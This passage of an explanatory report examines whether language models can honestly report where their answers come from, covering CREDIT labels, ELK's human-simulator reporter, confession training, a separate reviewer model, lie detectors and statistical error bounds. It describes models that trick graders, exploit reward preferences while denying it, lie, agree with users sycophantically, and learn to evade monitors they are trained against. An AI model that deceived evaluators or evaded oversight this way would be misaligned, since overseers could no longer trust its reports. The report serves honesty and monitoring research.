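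The rule is still useful, because a user who suggests 32 wants to know whether the model's agreement is independent evidence. But it conflicts with what untrained models seem to report. In the cache experiments, models reported "context" whenever a document supported an answer, even when they could have given the answer without it, and CREDIT would mark the reports in those cases wrong. A model trained this way may have to override the trace left by answering, or combine it with a judgment about what it already knew.

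### Training for confidence instead

Developers can reduce false answers without labels for sources. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. On four sets of questions, with no documents to consult, Llama 3.1 8B's false answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while its correct answers fell only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. It declined to answer nearly half of the questions, up from about 15% before training.

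He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, let the user choose how careful the model should be. The prompt states a target accuracy $p$, and a wrong answer costs $p/(1-p)$. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$q - \frac{p}{1-p}(1-q) = \frac{q-p}{1-p},$$

which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $p$. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a Qwen3 model with four billion weights went from declining 19% of questions to declining 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. The method did worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of stored facts. There the model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, hardly better than the 39 points for a model that had trained only to be right.

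Neither reward depends on where an answer came from. (The same goes for rewards based on a model's stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that some of these can even encourage wrong answers, since a model can be well calibrated about an answer it knows to be wrong.) If Lindqvist was in fact born in Uppsala, the two kinds of training treat her case like this:

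| How the model answered | Reward in TruthRL | Label in CREDIT |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled "Uppsala" | +1 | None |
| Inferred "Uppsala" from her school | +1 | None |
| Guessed "Uppsala" from her surname | +1 | None |
| Took "Uppsala" from the obituary, not knowing it before | +1 | Obituary |
| Took "Gävle" from a mistaken obituary | −1 | Obituary |

A model's confidence is related to the source of its answer, because a model that couldn't have answered alone is more likely to have relied on the user's suggestion. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking the untrained models whether they knew the answer to each question. Among answers that agreed with the user, the models' replies distinguished suggestions that had influenced the answer from those that hadn't with a balanced accuracy of 0.56 to 0.66 on the two larger sets of questions, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for CREDIT. Training a model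 to predict what it knows might narrow that gap.

Training a model to decline would probably stop many guesses based on surnames, because these are often wrong. It would do less to discourage answers based on strong associations, which refusal training also struggled to single out.

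## What a guarantee of honest source reports would require

Training methods so far make source reports right more often. A guarantee would have to put an upper limit on how often they are wrong. It would first need a definition of "honest", which could mean that the claim is true, that the model is sincere, or that the stated source is the one the answer depended on.

### Three promises

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. Suppose a football referee trusts a linesman's mistaken flag and gives offside. The call is honest but not truthful. If the referee later says, and believes, that he saw the offside himself, he is still honest, but he is also wrong about his source.

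The same can happen to a model. Suppose Marta Lindqvist really was born in Uppsala:

| What happens | Claim true? | Model sincere? | Source right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many web pages wrongly say Gävle. The model learned this, repeats it and reports recalling it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored knowledge favours Gävle. The model says "Uppsala" to agree with the user, and reports recalling it | Yes | No | No |
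| The model accepts "Gävle" from a mistaken obituary, but mistakes it for something it recalled | No | Yes | No |
| Stored knowledge favours Uppsala. The model says "Gävle" to agree with the user, and credits the user | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, a guarantee about sources would hold and the user would still get the wrong town. A sincere model can also name the wrong source. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. For source reports, this means that a sincere model will name the right source only if it has access to information that distinguishes the possible sources. Nobody seems to have shown that a model can use such information to tell recall from reconstruction.

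### Labels that people can check

Counting errors in source reports requires a rule for what an error is. The best candidate is the counterfactual rule behind CREDIT's labels. This rule is practical for documents in a prompt and for planted facts, but not for ordinary facts that a model learned from many texts.

The labels also need a lower error rate than the one being guaranteed. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reporter will seem to make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 tests, so the test can't confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found it hard to get good labels for a related property, whether a model's answer is a lie. When GPT-5 reviewed their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed.

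Many facts have no single source, so some of the labels needed to meet this requirement don't exist. Models could report "several sources" or "unknown" in such cases. But a model that always reported "unknown" would never be wrong, so the guarantee would also have to cover how often the model names a source.

### Reports that depend on the process

A model that outputs "I recall this" about every famous person might be right 95% of the time, but it would fail where the user most needs a warning. The source report should therefore depend causally on the process it describes. If researchers change how the model produces an answer but keep the text the same, the report should change, as it did in the cache transplants.

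Users who need accurate reports can reasonably ignore the mechanism if someone has measured a shortcut's accuracy on the questions they ask. Models in Hopkins and colleagues' tests were better at judging whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than at answering whether they themselves had lied, so reading a transcript can be more accurate than self-report. The mechanism matters on other questions, because a shortcut fails when its clue no longer indicates the source.

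Causal dependence on the source isn't enough to guarantee honest reports. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B's answers in the word-pair test depended on who had supplied the word, but the model reversed the labels.

### How many tests, and how many false alarms

Suppose each source report has the same probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible:

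$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes 300 tests without an error, a developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without an error, or about 47,000 with one error. CREDIT's labels need five answers per test, so 30,000 tests would take 150,000 answers. That is practical when the sources are documents in a prompt, but nobody could retrain a large model 30,000 times to test sources in its training data.

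The tests also have to be independent and new. A hundred questions about each of 300 people may amount to little more than 300 independent tests. If developers correct the model's mistakes and run the same questions again, a clean result is weak evidence of how the model will do on other questions.

The main reason to distrust a bound on the average error is that the error rate may be much higher on some rare kind of question. Suppose one question in 1,000 makes the model prone to infer an answer from strong associations. A test of 30,000 questions would then include about 30 of these, and if the model made no errors on them, that would show only that its error rate on such questions is below about 10%. Probes detected associated hallucinations much less well than other false answers, which suggests that such weak spots exist. Developers can test rare cases separately only if they have thought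 of them.

The error rate of a monitor also differs from the share of its warnings that are wrong. Suppose a model recalls 900 of its 1,000 answers and reconstructs the other 100, and a monitor is right 90% of the time on each kind:

| | Labelled "recalled" | Labelled "reconstructed" |
|---|---|---|
| 900 recalled answers | 810 | 90 |
| 100 reconstructed answers | 10 | 90 |

If a model recalls 900 claims and reconstructs 100, and a monitor identifies each kind correctly 90% of the time, almost 99% of its "recalled" labels will be right but half of its "reconstructed" labels will be wrong. Even if the monitor were right 99% of the time on each kind, 9 of its 108 "reconstructed" labels would be wrong. Researchers often test monitors on equal numbers of each kind, which hides the problem because 90% of the first monitor's "reconstructed" labels would then be right, as would 90% of its "recalled"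 labels.

### When people can't check the answer

These figures apply only to questions like those in the tests. Users will also ask about facts whose source in the model nobody can establish, and a guarantee that excluded such questions would be of little use.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the general problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake while the footage still looked fine. To predict that footage correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations, and the problem is to get it to report the theft.

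The natural approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that reads these activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the training uses those. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator reports what the AI's activations represent about the diamond.
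- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and reports that.

The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training and disagree only when the footage would fool people. But if people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better in training because it copies those mistakes.

A model that learns to report its sources could go wrong in the same way. It could report what an evaluator would conclude from the question, the answer and any documents, rather than how it arrived at "Uppsala". An evaluator who reads a fluent answer about a well-known chemist will probably conclude that the model recalled it.

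Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument. Suppose an evaluator gives perfect feedback during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. If the training process does not favor any one system over others that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that does as well as possible in training will simulate the evaluator.

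The theorem rules out certainty about honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. Real training may well favour some systems over others that behave identically. The theorem also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. This assumption may fail for source reports, because "recalled" and "reconstructed" may not match any division inside the model. Christiano and colleagues treat such mismatches as a central part of the problem.

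Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, reach a similar result for supervisors who see only text and lack the resources to check everything. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should give the conclusion if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. A supervisor who can't look up the study sees the same text either way and has to give the same reward, so the model can't learn the difference from the reward. The argument no longer applies if the supervisor can see the model's internal signals or knows the facts independently.

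Researchers can independently know the sources of some claims, because they can plant a fact or remove a document themselves. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar approach, in which the person who tampers with the vault also writes the training answers. They object that a reporter could learn to recognize any tampering a person could devise and still miss an attack that no person would understand. Similarly, a model trained to report its sources might learn to recognize planted facts, for example by how recently it learned them, and report whichever source seems plausible for everything else.

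### Proposed replies

Researchers have proposed several ways to make training favor the direct translator. The first three in this table come from Christiano and colleagues. The other two come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes.

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize complex reporters | A translator doesn't need to contain a model of human reasoning | Translating a huge AI's representations may be more complex than simulating a person |
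| Penalize computation | A translator can reuse the AI's own work | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
| Penalize reliance on the predicted footage | The AI represents the theft before it predicts the footage | What people will believe may be clear before what is true |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers should be useful | The reporter can hide a code in its answers |
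| Penalize answers that jump when the AI's activations barely change | A simulator's answer flips when a theft becomes just too quick to see | Small changes in the activations may represent large changes in the world |

These failures are hypothetical, and some may be unlikely. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that will still work on much more capable systems. Of these penalties, they find the one on computation the most promising. They think it is necessary to use something beyond the reporter's answers, as all three of their penalties do.

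*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a more recent reply, describes varying the quality of the evaluation during training and conditioning the model on that quality. After training, developers would ask the model for the answer that suits an ideal evaluator. For source reports, that evaluator would know the model's whole training history and how the model computed its answer. No such evaluator can appear in training, so the method still relies on the model generalizing as its developers hope.

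*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for tasks that people can't supervise. Some methods trained models on easy cases, and others used no correct answers. No method reliably handled all three of the realistic difficulties tested, such as training sets in which one kind of example is much more common than the other.

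A guarantee of honest source reports could name the kinds of question it covers. One could argue that it is unfair to demand that source reports work on every possible input, since no product does. But users would need to know when a question fell outside the guarantee's range, and they couldn't tell from the fluency of the answer.

### Confessions

OpenAI researchers have tried to remove a model's incentive to hide its faults by training it to write a "confession" after its answer and rewarding the confession only for honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they compare this to an anonymous tip line. The model can earn a reward for reporting its own bad behaviour and keep any reward the behaviour earned.

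In one experiment, a model learned to trick a weak grader about how many words it had written on each line. With confession training, it also learned to admit this almost every time.

Sam Marks, who works on similar methods at Anthropic, doubts that confession training has clearly made models more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before the training. OpenAI's researchers examined errors from before and after it and found no deliberate omissions. The training may have improved the confessions mainly by making them more thorough.

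Marks sees clearer benefits where a model would otherwise have lied. In work by Marks's group, self-report training raised average honesty from 27% to 52% on five new tests, three of which used models trained to lie. In another group's experiment, training a model to admit its mistakes had almost no effect on later tests when the model already did so.

Source training would need examples in which the model would otherwise name the wrong source, like those CREDIT uses. Confession training alone wouldn't supply the correct source labels, because a judge reading only the conversation often can't tell whether the model recalled an answer or made it up.

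### A separate reviewer

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) separate the reviewer from the model that answers, so training the reviewer can't change the answers. They do this by adding a small set of weights that are off while the model answers and on while it writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training reviews. It compared the model's responses to the same task under a neutral instruction and a biased one, such as an instruction to be kind about a user's essay, which gave it more information than a single response would. Dietz explains in *Split Personality Training*, a longer report on the project, that this precaution is needed because a reviewer trained on reviews that describe mistakes the model didn't make learns to guess what it is expected to say.

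The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of a grading system, such as one for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. The reviewer caught 96.6% of the responses that exploited these preferences, while an ordinary Llama reading the same responses caught 46.1%. The reviewer also passed 95.3% of the clean responses. Without the reviewer, the model never admitted exploiting the preferences. The reviewer performed equally well when its training left out all topics related to exploiting rewards.

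This doesn't show that the reviewer used information about how each response was produced. Its weights encoded the invented preferences, so it could recognize a pointless population figure just by reading the response. The ordinary Llama had no such knowledge, and a fairer test would give it the list of preferences. The reviewer was also less accurate overall when it worked from the original activations (85% to 87%) than when it reprocessed the conversation with its own weights switched on (96%).

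Dietz and colleagues used a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, to estimate how much the reviews depended on the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. They swapped the neutral and biased instructions but kept the responses the same. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a reviewer trained and tested on Gemma's own responses, but by 4.5 points for one that used responses from Qwen3 14B. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge and the rest to surface clues. The estimate is rough because the two sets of responses may differ in other ways.

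The reviewer generalized well to most faults it hadn't been trained on, but it was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that detecting them requires a different ability, telling "I made this up" from "I retrieved this from training data", and that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. The failure to generalize therefore occurred in the part of their work closest to source monitoring.

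The reviewer's "fail" verdicts would also be unreliable if faults were rare. If 1% of responses were faulty, about five in six of those verdicts would be false alarms, even if the reviewer were as accurate as it was in the main test.

### Lie detectors that did not generalize

Hopkins and colleagues collected lies from open models in 12 settings. In one, they asked a model a factual question neutrally, then asked again while it played a press officer with a reason to deny the truth. They trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied in such conversations.

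The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than a good prompt with no training. More varied training examples didn't help. The detectors transferred mainly between similar settings, such as two in which the model claimed to be incapable of a task.

One of the settings resembles a source report. The model learned from examples that a star marked the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It then chose starred options that were wrong and justified them from the subject matter, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may have no access to the reason for its choice when it writes the explanation. If so, training it to admit the influence would mean training it to report something it can't access. They didn't test this directly, and a model's access may well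 differ between kinds of influence.

Larger models did much better without any training, and Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. But models of every size did better when asked about another AI's lie than about their own. Judging another AI's lie requires only the transcript, so the high scores may reflect skill at reading transcripts more than access to their own reasoning. That skill would not reveal whether a model had recalled a birthplace or inferred it when both answers read the same.

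### After the next update

A guarantee also has to hold for versions of the model later than the one researchers tested. Further training can change the activations that a report relies on, and in one of the two earlier studies it changed the reasoning direction. A separate reviewer has the same problem, because an update to the main model changes the reviewer's input.

Training against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) finds that training with a lie detector reduces deception only if the detector catches a high share of lies, the training uses responses collected in advance instead of new ones the model generates as it trains, and a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Developers who used source reports as a reward would need to check for evasion too.

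Source reports don't have to stay honest through further training if each new version is tested on new questions, with labels that don't depend on the model's own reports. Promising an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then require another 30,000 tests for every update.

### A weaker promise

Developers could promise a measured error rate for a specific model version and type of question. For example, they could state that when the model credits an attached document, it is wrong less than 1% of the time, based on 300 tests with no errors. They could then keep checking a random sample of real answers by removing the credited document and asking the question again. If the error rate rose to 1%, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

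Outside checking can also catch false claims, whatever their source. Mason and Anand tested four models of four to eight billion weights on 200 questions, half of which had no answer. The models responded correctly 75.8% of the time, either by answering or by declining. The researchers then simulated checking some of the responses and replacing the fabrications with a refusal to answer. These are the percentages correct afterwards:

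| How they chose responses to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By length | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| By the model's uncertainty about each token | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| By uncertainty, with a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

By a rough calculation, checking a random 30% and correcting every error found would give about 83%, so choosing carefully what to check makes a difference. But length alone provides much of the benefit, and the test had far more unanswerable questions than ordinary use probably does.

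The models were more certain about invented references than about real ones, so their uncertainty was misleading for citations. Looking up a reference can show whether it exists and, if it does, whether it supports the claim.

For stored knowledge, developers could make a narrower promise, such as an error rate for CREDIT's "none", the report that nothing the user supplied determined the answer. Users would then know how far to trust that report, but they would still have to look up Lindqvist's birthplace.
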